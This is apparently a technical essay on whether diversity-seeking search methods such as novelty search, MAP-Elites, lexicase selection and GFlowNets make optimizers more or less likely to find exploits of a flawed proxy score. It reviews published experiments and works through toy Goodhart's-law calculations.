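One of their problems was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The ordinary score is the number of squares visited before the first illegal move. Splitting the board into quarters gives four scores, each from 0 to 16. Suppose that three candidates have these scores:

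| Candidate | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |

Selection on the total would always choose B. Lexicase selection chooses A whenever quarter 1 comes first and C whenever quarter 4 does, so each of these specialists becomes a parent a quarter of the time without any reward for being unusual.

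Boldi and colleagues compared versions of lexicase selection using 1, 4, 16 and 64 scores with MAP-Elites, with ten runs each and the same total number of evaluations. MAP-Elites used final position as its descriptor. On the knight's tour, the versions with 16 and 64 scores found longer tours than MAP-Elites. In a deceptive maze, MAP-Elites reached the exit, but every version with more than one score reached it sooner. Lexicase selection also had a higher total score across the map of final positions, although MAP-Elites directly optimizes that total.

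A third task tested how many positions in a maze a robot could reach while using little energy. With 64 scores based on different parts of the maze, lexicase selection again beat MAP-Elites on the total across the map. Scores based on different periods of the run worked well in the deceptive maze but not here. Boldi and colleagues concluded that quality-diversity methods generally explore better when a problem is not deceptive.

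This suggests that a search can cross low-scoring regions without a novelty bonus. If it can reach the exit of a deceptive maze that way, it can probably reach some exploits too, though this is an inference, because the experiments measured problem-solving and did not count exploits. Lexicase selection might even favour some exploits, since a candidate that exploits a flaw in one of 64 scores can become a parent despite a poor total score.

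However, lexicase selection keeps a population varied, which is partly why Boldi and colleagues chose it. With only one score, it picks the top scorer, and that version failed the deceptive maze. The experiment therefore compares two ways of maintaining diversity. It shows that a search doesn't have to reward difference explicitly, not that variety has no effect on what a search can reach. If anything, the single-score version's failure supports the claim that variety extends reach. A designer who removes a novelty bonus may still have a search that explores widely for other reasons.

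Other research on lexicase selection has mixed results. In *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*, Jundt and Helmuth (2019) tested selection methods on ten introductory programming problems, with 100 runs for each method on each problem. Novelty search solved only two of the nine problems they tried it on. Lexicase selection consistently beat it, and also beat tournament selection, which picks the candidate with the best total from a small random group. A program had to produce the right output for 100 or more test cases, so its outputs could be new in a huge number of ways that brought it no closer to a solution.

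The effect of adding novelty scores to lexicase selection has varied by setting. In *An Exploration of Exploration*, Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2021) used an artificial problem designed to measure exploration. They confirmed that lexicase selection explores more than tournament selection, but found evidence that adding novelty scores can make lexicase selection explore less. Jundt and Helmuth found that novelty scores helped in longer runs.

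Work since 2023 has examined when lexicase selection's advantage holds. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) studied population size and redundant test cases, which it treats as hidden parameters of the method. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) considers whether tournament selection, which is much faster, would be enough when combined with down-sampling, in which each generation is scored on a random subset of the test cases. If so, the equivalent-reach argument would be stronger, since tournament selection is closer to ordinary optimization. But changing the test cases may itself help keep a population varied, so the same objection could apply.

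### Divided effort

A search with a fixed budget has to divide it among the kinds of solution it keeps. If each kind gets fewer evaluations, its score may rise less, and the search may stop before reaching the point where the proxy fails. Whether this happens depends on how the search produces new solutions.

Suppose a search draws 100,000 solutions independently and their proxy scores follow a normal distribution. The highest score will be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. If we sort the same solutions into 10,000 groups of ten, the highest score in a typical group is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The highest score overall does not change, because the solution with that score is also the best in its own group.

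Dividing the solutions into groups therefore doesn't protect a designer who uses only the top scorer. In the simple model of regressional Goodhart, where half of any score is error on average, the expected gap for the top scorer is about 2.2 standard deviations with or without the groups. The expected gap for the best solution in a typical group is only about 0.8, but this helps only a designer who uses solutions from such groups.

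The result is very different when a search improves solutions step by step. Suppose each evaluation has a one in ten chance of raising a solution's score by a point. Using 100,000 evaluations on one solution raises its score by about 10,000 points. Using ten evaluations on each of 10,000 solutions raises their scores by one point on average, and the luckiest solution's by about six. Improvements usually get harder to find as the score rises, so the real difference would be smaller, but the divided search would still do worse.

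In practice, an improvement found in one group can spread to others, because offspring in MAP-Elites can land in a different cell from their parent. This may explain the high top scores in Mouret and Clune's early results. Dividing the budget can do little harm to the search, or even help it, when one kind of solution is a useful step towards another.

The argument needs a further assumption to support the second view. On its own, less climbing would mean fewer or milder exploits, which is closer to the claim that diversity limits the damage. Diversity would leave the rate and severity of exploits unchanged only if the loss from dividing the budget roughly cancelled the gain from exploring more widely. That could happen for a particular problem and budget, but there is no general reason to expect it.

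The difference between the methods also depends on the budget. In the version of the switch problem where the score rises steadily, the hill climber almost always succeeds within 500 evaluations, while MAP-Elites usually does not. With 10,000, both succeed. Jundt and Helmuth saw a similar pattern when they added novelty scores to lexicase selection. After 300 generations, the combined method differed significantly from ordinary lexicase selection on only one problem. After 1,000 generations, it did significantly better overall. It was slower to find solutions on average but kept finding them for longer. If exploits follow the same pattern, a short comparison could make diversity look harmless even where a longer one would show more exploits.

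## The case that diversity limits the damage of a flawed proxy

One argument for the third view is that a search that divides its effort may stop short of the proxy's worst failures. Three other arguments are stronger. First, novelty search never selects for a high proxy score, so it puts no direct optimization pressure on the proxy. Second, varied candidates are less likely to share one flaw than near-copies are. Third, a search can take its variety from trusted data, which keeps it closer to the solutions on which the designer saw the proxy work.

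### Searching without the score

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that an ambitious objective rarely reveals the steps needed to reach it, because those steps may look nothing like it. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when the wearer pulls and loosens only when the wearer pushes both fingers further in.

They see the same pattern in Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and could build on each other's published work. Users produced recognizable faces, cars and butterflies, but these pictures mostly did not resemble their immediate ancestors. Users who aimed for a particular kind of image often failed. When Woolley and Stanley set finished pictures as targets for Picbreeder's algorithm, it could not effectively evolve them again.

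The maze experiments also support the argument. In the harder of the two original mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and fitness-driven search in three. Lehman and Stanley later ran novelty search, fitness-driven search and random selection ten times each on 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either of the other two. All three did worse as the shortest route to the exit grew longer, and even novelty search reliably solved few of the mazes where that route was more than 80 steps.

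These results concern deception, but they extend to exploits because a search cannot climb towards an exploit if it isn't rewarded for higher scores. The evolved radio receiver, for example, developed because amplified noise already earned partial credit, which novelty search does not give. In the simple noise model, selecting on the score inflates the winner's gap, whereas a solution chosen without looking at the score has an expected gap of zero.

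But scores can become extreme even when a search does not select for them. In 50 runs with a two-legged robot, novelty search, which did not select for distance, produced controllers that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-driven search. The best controller from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-driven search travelled 6.8 metres. Distance is an imperfect proxy for walking, since a robot can gain some by falling as far as possible.

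Novelty search also doesn't specify how to choose a final solution, and if a designer chooses with a flawed proxy, any exploit in the archive could be selected. Novelty search may be good at collecting exploits, since Lehman and Stanley list finding hidden bugs in models of software as one of its applications.

### Hedging with varied candidates

A designer who can test several solutions has another reason to want variety. If the proxy overrates one design, it probably overrates near-copies of it too, so the designer learns little more from testing ten of them than from testing one. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, apply this reasoning to drug discovery, where a simulation of how well a molecule binds to a protein stands in for tests on cells, which stand in for clinical trials. They consider diversity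 particularly important when the scoring is uncertain.

Their method, the generative flow network or GFlowNet, learns to produce each solution x with a probability proportional to its score R(x):

π(x) = R(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the scores of all possible solutions. It builds a molecule piece by piece. The possible steps form a network of pipes, with water entering at the empty molecule and an amount R(x) leaving at each finished one. Training adjusts the flows until as much water enters each junction as leaves it. The program then chooses each next piece in proportion to the flow in that direction.

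If three molecules score 10, 9 and 1, a trained GFlowNet produces them 50, 45 and 5 percent of the time, whereas a maximizer produces only the first. Bengio and colleagues also trained on scores raised to the fourth power, which would change these shares to about 60, 40 and less than 0.01 percent. The exponent therefore controls how strongly the proxy influences which molecules are produced.

In one experiment, the proxy was a neural network that predicted how well a molecule would bind. The 1,000 best molecules from the GFlowNet had an average similarity of 0.44, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.62 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But the extra variety did not keep the search away from extreme scores. The proxy's dataset contained 233 molecules that scored above 8. The best GFlowNet run found 2,339, of which only 39 were in the dataset. The other 2,300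 could be discoveries or errors of the proxy, and we can't tell which from the proxy's scores.

A second experiment checked the proxy against a more compute-intensive simulation. In each round, the method proposed 200 molecules, the simulation scored them, and the proxy was trained on the results. The GFlowNet found better molecules than MARS, a sampling method whose proposals were less varied. This supports using diversity as a hedge against a flawed proxy, but the simulation's scores were used both to judge the molecules and to correct the proxy, so the benefit came from diversity combined with regular checks.

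Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023) tested the hedge more directly in *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*. Their task was to divide a program's operations among four processors so that it finishes as early as possible. The score is the speedup over a single processor, which cannot exceed 4. The proxy calculates this score quickly by assuming that the duration of each operation is known and that data moves between processors instantly. They then simulated three kinds of hardware, each of which breaks one of these assumptions.

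The GFlowNet and PPO each generated 1,000 schedules, and the proxy kept the best 100. A genetic algorithm supplied 100 from its final population, and list scheduling, a standard rule of thumb, supplied one. The simulated hardware then picked the fastest schedule from each set. The table gives the average speedups for one program, along with the average number of edits needed to turn one schedule in a set into another:

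| Method | Edits between schedules | Proxy speedup | Inaccurate durations | Limited bandwidth | High latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List scheduling | 0 | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Genetic algorithm | 56 | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| PPO | 85 | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| GFlowNet | 95 | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |

All four methods score about equally on the proxy, but their schedules perform very differently when bandwidth is limited. In that setting, list scheduling has a predicted speedup over one processor of 3.23 and an actual speedup of 1.02, a gap of 2.21. The GFlowNet's gap is at most about 1.4. Some of its advantage over list scheduling comes from having 100 schedules tested instead of one, but PPO and the genetic algorithm also had 100 tested. Their results also varied much more between runs.

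The GFlowNet again did best on programs from the company's own product development, though still on simulated hardware. PPO's training did not converge on these programs. Its schedules were more varied than the genetic algorithm's but ran more slowly, and they scored poorly even on the proxy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that high diversity alone is not enough. Diversity works as a hedge only if the candidates also score well on a proxy that is right most of the time.

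### Matching the spread of trusted data

Novelty search and GFlowNets can both propose solutions unlike anything the designer has checked. *Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) presents DynAMO, a method whose kind of diversity discourages this. It is for design problems in which engineers have measurements of past designs but cannot test new ones during the search. The engineers instead train a model on those measurements and search for designs it rates highly. The model is the proxy, and it may badly overrate designs that differ from its data.

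Yao and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes expected score puts all its probability on the top-scoring designs. If those designs share a flaw, then every proposal has it. DynAMO instead maximizes

J = (average predicted score) − (β/τ) · KL(q‖p),

where q is the distribution of proposed designs and p is a reference distribution estimated from the dataset. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), is the average of ln(q/p) over the proposals. It is large when the search often proposes designs that are rare in p. The setting τ controls how strongly p favours designs with good measurements, and β controls the strength of the penalty. DynAMO also trains a second network, called a source critic, to tell real designs from proposed ones, and limits how different the two groups may look to it.

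The penalty restrains a search less strictly than a quantilizer, which caps how much more likely any single solution can become. Suppose one type of design has a one-in-a-million probability under p. A search that proposes only that type has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. A search that proposes it 1% of the time and otherwise follows p makes it 10,000 times more common, but has a divergence of only about 0.08. A large batch could therefore still include a rare exploit.

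Yao and colleagues tested DynAMO on six tasks involving DNA sequences, molecules, superconductors and the body shape of a four-legged robot. They combined it with six standard optimizers, each of which proposed 128 designs. An oracle that the optimizers could not query then scored the designs. The oracle represents the goal here, though for superconductors it is also a statistical model.

The table compares each optimizer with and without DynAMO, averaged over the tasks. The quality columns show by how many points the best of the 128 designs beat the best one in the dataset, on a scale where 0 and 100 are the worst and best designs in a larger collection. The diversity columns show how much further apart the proposals were than the designs in the dataset:

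| Optimizer | Quality alone | Quality with DynAMO | Diversity alone | Diversity with DynAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6.8 | 14.2 | −53.2 | 27.8 |
| Adam | 0.5 | 14.5 | −52.4 | 35.7 |
| CMA-ES | 14.4 | 17.5 | 9.5 | 55.2 |
| CoSyNE | −0.6 | 12.3 | −52.1 | −20.7 |
| Bayesian, expected improvement | 18.7 | 20.7 | 47.1 | 74.2 |
| Bayesian, upper confidence bound | 19.4 | 20.5 | 43.5 | 59.4 |

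DynAMO improved both quality and diversity for every optimizer. The gains in quality were largest for Adam and CoSyNE, which had barely matched the dataset without it, and small for the two Bayesian methods. The diversity figures average over different distance measures, so their size is hard to interpret. But five of the six are well above zero, so the proposals did not simply match the spread of the trusted dataset, which would give values near zero.

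It is also unclear how much of the quality improvement comes from diversity. Yao and colleagues introduced the divergence penalty to increase diversity and the source critic to prevent errors on unfamiliar designs. An earlier method, GAMBO, uses a source critic without the penalty. With gradient ascent, GAMBO's best designs beat the dataset by 10.5 points and DynAMO's by 14.2. With the first Bayesian method, the margins were almost equal, at 20.8 for GAMBO and 20.7 for DynAMO. This suggests that the penalty improves quality when the optimizer is weaker, although the two methods also differ in other details.

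DynAMO did less well on the median of the 128 designs, where several existing methods beat it. Yao and colleagues consider the best design more important, because the purpose is to find one excellent design. That is reasonable if a laboratory can test all 128, but if it can build only one and chooses it by the model's prediction, it may miss the best design.

### When the proxy makes the final choice

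Suppose that a search returns ten candidates, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being an exploit, and that exploits always outscore honest solutions. If someone checks all ten against the goal, the search fails only when every candidate is an exploit, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. If the proxy picks the winner, an exploit wins unless all ten are honest, so the search fails 99.9 percent of the time. The number of independent candidates has opposite effects in the two cases:

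| Independent candidates | Failure rate if the goal decides | Failure rate if the proxy decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Ten near-copies would either all have the flaw or all lack it, so selecting among them would fail 50 percent of the time, whether by the goal or by the proxy. Replacing them with varied candidates almost eliminates failure if the final selection is by the goal, and nearly guarantees it if the selection is by the proxy.

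Many real procedures use the proxy to choose which candidates to check against the goal. Suppose the designer can check only three of the ten candidates and takes the three with the highest proxy scores. All three will be exploits whenever the ten include at least three, which happens 94.5 percent of the time. Three chosen at random would all be exploits only 12.5 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also let their proxy choose which schedules to test, but they kept 100, and the proxy was accurate enough that these included good schedules. A proxy that ranked every exploit above every honest solution could have filled all 100 places with exploits.

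This protection also depends on the candidates failing independently. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one flaw makes all ten candidates fail, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. Then checking every candidate still finds no working one about 10 percent of the time, and adding more candidates barely helps. A descriptor that separates solutions by appearance gives little protection if they all depend on the same simulator fault.

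The harm from proxy selection depends on the assumption that exploits outscore honest solutions. If exploits and honest solutions had the same distribution of scores, selecting by proxy score would yield an exploit half the time, however many candidates there were.

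## Whether unusual solutions are also high-scoring ones

Extremal Goodhart concerns solutions with very high proxy scores, while diversity pressure favors rare solutions regardless of score. The case against diversity holds only where these two groups overlap, though arguments about diversity often treat them as the same. The amount of overlap depends mainly on which traits the search varies.

### A correlation inside a disc

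*Goodhart Taxonomy* contains an abstract example that makes it possible to calculate both tails. The proxy M and the goal G are correlated and normally distributed, but only solutions inside a circular boundary are possible. The correlation describes where solutions usually fall. The boundary describes what can exist at all, and it need not respect the correlation. Garrabrant gives no numbers, so suppose that M and G each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that their correlation is 0.8, and that the disc has radius 5:

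M² + G² ≤ 25.

Well inside the disc, a solution that scores M has an expected goal value G of 0.8M. Nearer the edge, the boundary excludes the solutions with the highest G, which lowers the average. At M = 4, the average would be 3.2 without the boundary, but the boundary limits G to 3 and the average drops to about 2.6. At M = 5, the only possible solution has G = 0.

A search that draws solutions from this distribution and keeps the highest scorer approaches that point very slowly:

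| Ordinary draws | M of the top scorer | G of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 1.7 |

The boundary slightly affects the figure of 3.7. Without a boundary, the expected highest of 10,000 normal draws is about 3.86, according to the approximation (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for n draws in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

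The winner's goal value peaks near 10,000 draws and then falls, which is extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant's remedy is to choose an option whose proxy value is high, but not so high that the option lies in a drastically different domain. In the table, a designer who stops at 10,000 draws does better than one who continues to a billion.

Rarity is a different matter. The probability density at a point in the disc is proportional to

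exp(−(M² − 1.6MG + G²) / 0.72),

which is the same at (3.7, 2.7) as at (−3.7, −2.7). The winner of 10,000 draws is therefore exactly as rare as a solution that is terrible on both measures. A solution with M = 2 and G = −2 is about 470,000 times rarer than either, because the proxy and the goal seldom disagree so much. It is badly overrated, yet about 230 of the 10,000 ordinary draws would outscore it, so a designer who kept only the top scorer would never use it.

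Suppose a search spreads 10,000 points evenly over the disc. This resembles the uniform sampling that *Novelty search* describes as the method's long-run behaviour. The top scorer has an M of about 5.0 and a G near 0. Ordinary sampling would need tens of quadrillions of draws to get as close to the edge. About 760 of the evenly spread points have an M above 3.7, and their average G is zero.

Covering the space evenly also removes the correlation between score and goal. At any score, the possible goal values extend equally far above and below zero, so a solution with M = 2.5 has an expected goal value of 0, compared with 2.0 in the ordinary distribution. Garrabrant's remedy no longer works, because a moderately high score is as uninformative as an extreme one. The proxy fails at every score because the search changed which solutions are common.

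This result depends heavily on the shape of the boundary. Suppose the possible solutions filled a tilted ellipse that follows the correlation, again with a highest possible score of 5. The best of 10,000 ordinary draws would have an M of about 3.9 and a G of about 3.1. The best of 10,000 evenly spread points would do better on both, with an M of about 5.0 and a G of about 4.0. The disc example shows that reaching rare solutions can be disastrous, but whether it is depends on which solutions are possible, and a designer usually doesn't know that.

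### Changing the traits that the search varies

To cover the disc evenly, a search needs descriptors that span both M and G. A designer can easily include the proxy score as a descriptor, but usually can't measure G. Descriptors could still span G indirectly, through traits that affect it.

A descriptor that spans only M has a more limited effect. The top scorer still ends up near M = 5 and G = 0, because there are no other solutions at that edge of the disc. But at moderate scores the usual relation between M and G still holds, so a solution with M = 2.5 has an expected G of 2.0.

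Suppose instead that the search varies a third trait that is independent of both M and G, such as a robot's colour. Spreading 10,000 solutions evenly across colours does not change their scores or goal values. The top scorer still has an M of about 3.7 and a G of about 2.7, even if half of the robots have colours that occur once in a billion ordinary draws.

A simple version of quality-diversity search would divide this trait into 100 cells, make 100 draws in each and keep the best scorer in every cell. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws as 5.015. By symmetry, the highest draw averages half that distance above the mean, so a typical cell's best solution has an M of about 2.5 and a G of about 2.0. The best solution in the whole map is still the best of all 10,000 draws.

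If nobody selects by M at any stage, a typical solution scores about zero:

| Traits the search varies | Solution the designer keeps | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary draws) | Top scorer | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| M and G | Top scorer | 5.0 | 0 |
| M and G | One at random | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| An independent trait | Top scorer | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| An independent trait, in 100 cells | Best in a typical cell | 2.5 | 2.0 |
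| An independent trait | One at random | 0 on average | 0 on average |

Only the second row combines extreme scores with a sharp drop in goal value. To produce this result, a search must vary the traits that matter and then select by proxy score.

Many real traits are partly related to the score. If a trait has a correlation of 0.5 with M, solutions four standard deviations above average on that trait have an average M of 2. Fewer than one ordinary draw in 30,000 is that extreme on the trait, but one in 44 has an M of 2 or more. A search can therefore find solutions that are extremely unusual on a trait but only moderately high on the proxy.

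### Novelty search, MAP-Elites and exploration bonuses

Pure novelty search finds solutions with rare values of its descriptor, but it doesn't select for score, so it won't preferentially stay near any high-scoring solutions it finds. MAP-Elites selects by score within every cell, so it pushes toward extreme proxy scores in many regions at once. The calculation with 100 independent draws per cell understates this effect, because MAP-Elites mutates the best solutions already found in the cells. In the disc, if every cell kept improving until it reached the boundary, all 100 would end up near M = 5 and G = 0. The map would then be full of exploits, even though the trait that defines its cells is unrelated to the proxy or the goal. Optimization within the cells would produce this result, and a single optimizer with enough evaluations would reach the same point.

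Suppose a learning agent gets an exploration bonus of 5 divided by the square root of the number of times it has visited an outcome. A familiar outcome with a task reward of 3.7 and 100 visits is worth 4.2. A new outcome with no task reward is worth 5 on the first visit but only 3.5 on the second, so the agent soon abandons it. A new outcome with a task reward of 5 is worth 10 at first and still 5.5 on the hundredth visit. The agent therefore tries rare outcomes and settles on those that score high. If the bonus rewards novelty only in a trait unrelated to the task reward, it does little to help the agent reach higher scores.

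*Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity* (Feiden and Garcke, 2023) tested searches of these kinds on 100 randomly generated mazes, with six runs per maze. An agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. Otherwise its reward depended on the straight-line distance from its last position to the exit, which made the mazes deceptive. Three of the searches used an evolution strategy, which repeatedly adds noise to an agent's settings and shifts them in the direction that helped. One optimized reward, one optimized the novelty of the agent's last position, and one optimized both.

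| Search | Mazes where it found the exit at any time | Mazes where it returned a solution | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 60% | 17.7% | 0.524 |
| Novelty only | 64.2% | 19.7% | 0.243 |
| Novelty and reward | 63.5% | 21.9% | 0.481 |
| MAP-Elites, last position | 86.8% | 86.8% | 0.969 |

The novelty-only search averaged less than half the reward of the reward-only search, but it found the exit slightly more often, and its best solutions reached the maximum reward. It lost most of what it found because this type of search doesn't automatically keep good solutions. MAP-Elites does keep them, and it had both the widest success and a very high average reward.

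The search that combined novelty with reward is only loosely comparable to an exploration bonus, since it measured novelty once per run instead of at every step. The results show which searches reach the proxy's maximum reward, which in these mazes always means that the agent has reached the exit. If a flaw in the proxy had produced the maximum reward instead, MAP-Elites would presumably have kept the solution that exploited it just as reliably, but Feiden and Garcke did not test this.

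### When the descriptor is aligned with the score

People who use novelty search to solve a problem tend to choose descriptors related to the score. According to Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, this choice requires knowing beforehand which features of behaviour affect fitness, but not how. A designer who follows this advice picks traits along which the score varies, which makes unusual solutions more likely to be high-scoring too.

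In quality-diversity search, people often want variety for its own sake, such as walking robots with different numbers of legs. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* describes the usual descriptors as orthogonal to quality, so this kind of search is usually closer to the colour example than to even coverage of the disc.

*Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) reports that some descriptors of this kind prevent the search from finding the best solutions to difficult problems. The fuller account in *Quality Diversity* compares 15 searches on one small maze and two much harder ones, running each search 20 times per maze. Five searches used the aligned descriptor, the robot's final position, and five used the unaligned one, the directions the robot mostly faced. Four combined the two descriptors, and one used only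 the straight-line distance to the exit.

On the small maze, every search found solutions in every run. On the two harder mazes, all five direction-based searches did significantly worse than the search that followed distance alone. On the hardest maze, only one of the five reached the exit, with two solutions in 20 runs. Every search that included final position did significantly better than the distance-only search. With the same mazes and budget, whether diversity helped or hurt therefore depended on the descriptor.

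Three runs on the small maze show that a search can produce full variety but low quality. MAP-Elites with the direction descriptor usually scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,024,000 for the whole map, but these runs scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. All 1,024 of their cells were full, but many contained robots that had driven around inside a trap near the start, facing different ways.

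The searches selected on a proxy, straight-line distance to the exit, while Pugh and colleagues judged the outcomes by the shortest route a robot could drive. The experiments therefore show that the direction-based searches mostly missed the maximum score. Their proxy scores may still have been high in general, since a robot in a dead end beside the exit also scores well.

Feiden and Garcke found a much smaller effect of alignment. MAP-Elites solved 86.8 percent of their mazes whether the descriptor was the last position or the main directions of movement. Their mazes were only six squares by six and may have been too easy for the descriptor to matter. That would agree with Pugh and colleagues, who saw direction-based searches fail only as the mazes got harder. Feiden and Garcke also noticed that the direction descriptor let solutions gather near the exit, which raised the map's total score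 without solving more mazes. So even a descriptor unrelated to the score can fill a map with high scorers when the selection inside each cell is effective.

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a search from exploring irrelevant differences, and most of them reintroduce the score. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* adds a fitness objective to novelty search. Kistemaker and Whiteson describe another method, minimal criteria novelty search, which credits a candidate for novelty only if it meets a minimum standard of performance.

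If the proxy sets that standard, even a mild threshold has a large effect in the disc. If a search evenly covers only the part of the disc where M is above 2, its solutions have an average M of 3.2 and an average G of 0. Ordinary draws that pass the same threshold have an average M of 2.4 and an average G of 1.9. Nearly every solution from the search is a high scorer because of the threshold, but with even coverage there is no longer a reason to expect high scorers to be good. Assuming again that the descriptors span both quantities, a search designed this way returns overrated solutions even without a final selection by proxy.

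As a different remedy, Pugh and colleagues use an aligned and an unaligned descriptor in the same search. In the fuller study, the best of these combinations were among the top performers on the combined measure of quality and variety in all three mazes. They solved the hard mazes more often than the direction-based searches, though generally less often than searches that used final position alone. Alignment helps when the proxy is sound because it leads to the best solutions, but it could also lead to exploits when the proxy is flawed, since the search does not distinguish high-scoring exploits from good solutions.

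### Rare features and rare behaviours

A search can also miss the rare behaviours its designer had in mind, because distance between descriptors is only a proxy for differences people would recognize. This seems to have happened in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, the study in which random sampling sometimes outdid novelty search. Mattson, Clark and Brown simulated swarms of 24 robots, each of which set its two wheel speeds according to whether its single sensor detected another robot straight ahead. Every swarm mixed two types of robot with different settings, so nine numbers specified the whole swarm.

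Novelty search and random sampling each produced 5,000 swarms, and the researchers counted the distinct behaviours among the swarms nearest the centres of 20 clusters. One set of descriptors consisted of five hand-designed measures, including average speed, scatter and group rotation. Another came from ResNet18, which had never been trained on swarms and converted a picture of the robots' paths into 512 numbers.

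The table gives the number of distinct behaviours, with the range across three ways of clustering. The hand-made descriptors here include separate measurements for each type of robot, and the ResNet18 descriptors use coloured paths to show the types:

| Descriptor | Novelty search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made measures | 8.3 to 8.7 | 5.7 to 7.3 |
| ResNet18 features | 4.3 to 5.0 | 7.0 to 8.3 |

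Of these two descriptors, only the hand-made measures gave novelty search an advantage. The ResNet18 features sorted the random swarms about as well as any other descriptor did, but when the search pursued novelty in them, 61 percent of the central swarms showed only random, uninteresting movement, compared with 27 percent for random sampling. With the hand-made measures, the figures were 38 percent for novelty search and 28 percent for random sampling.

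Incoherent movement can produce endless new pictures, so a search that rewards new pictures puts little pressure on the swarms to do anything else. A large distance in descriptor space is therefore weak evidence that a search has reached an unusual strategy, let alone one that would score high. The swarms had no performance score, so the study could not test whether unusual strategies score high. The study was also small, with three runs per method, and the researchers judged for themselves which behaviours were distinct.

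Their last experiment suggests that the sorting, as well as the search, had missed some of the rare behaviours. After each generation of novelty search, a person looked at the three most novel swarms and saved any interesting ones. This produced an average of 16.7 distinct behaviours from 150 swarms viewed, about twice the best result from automatic clustering. A person who looked at 150 random swarms found about 12. Novelty search had therefore reached more of the rare behaviours than random sampling did, but a person with a separate idea of what was worth keeping had to pick them out.

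## Whether the gap between proxy and goal is larger in the regions reached

An unusual, high-scoring solution does harm only if the proxy overrates it. The case against diversity assumes that proxies overrate solutions more, or more often, far from those the designer checked. Several theorems describe when selecting on a faulty score backfires, but they concern high-scoring solutions, not unusual ones. Experiments with language models test the assumption more directly.

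### Light and heavy tails

The proxy can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and the error, ξ, is the gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, define the error this way. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write G = M + ξ in one place, which would reverse the sign of the gap, but their results use M = G + ξ. The sign matters because only solutions with a positive gap can be exploits.

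When the goal and the error are independent and both standard normal, as in the simple model of regressional Goodhart, the expected goal value is half the score. The top 1 percent of solutions by score have an average goal value of 1.9, and the top 0.01 percent average 2.8. The correlation between score and goal is 0.71 over all solutions, 0.30 within the top 1 percent and 0.22 within the top 0.01 percent. Selecting for higher scores therefore still raises the average goal value, but the score becomes less useful for identifying the best of the remaining solutions.

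The result can change if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Under a standard normal distribution, an error above 8 is about 50 billion times rarer than one above 4, but under a power law with density proportional to 1/x⁴, it is only eight times rarer.

Suppose that the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, as in several of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases. To score 5, a perfect solution (G = 1) needs an error of 4, and a worthless one (G = 0) needs an error of 5. The table shows how many times likelier a solution with a given score is to be perfect than worthless:

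| Distribution of the error | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 90 | 36,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density proportional to 1/x⁴ | 16 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

If the proxy's error is normally distributed, a higher score is stronger evidence of a good solution. This is not so for an exponentially distributed error, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected goal value then levels off as the score rises. They call this weak Goodhart, meaning that further selection neither helps nor harms.

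With a power-law error, an extreme score is evidence of little except a large error. As the score increases, the expected goal value rises at first and then falls back towards the average for unselected solutions. Among the top scorers, score and goal become negatively correlated, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds some value tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that value. With the 1/x⁴ law, the average excess is half the value. Among solutions that score at least 11, worthless ones exceed 11 by 5.5 on average and perfect ones by 5.

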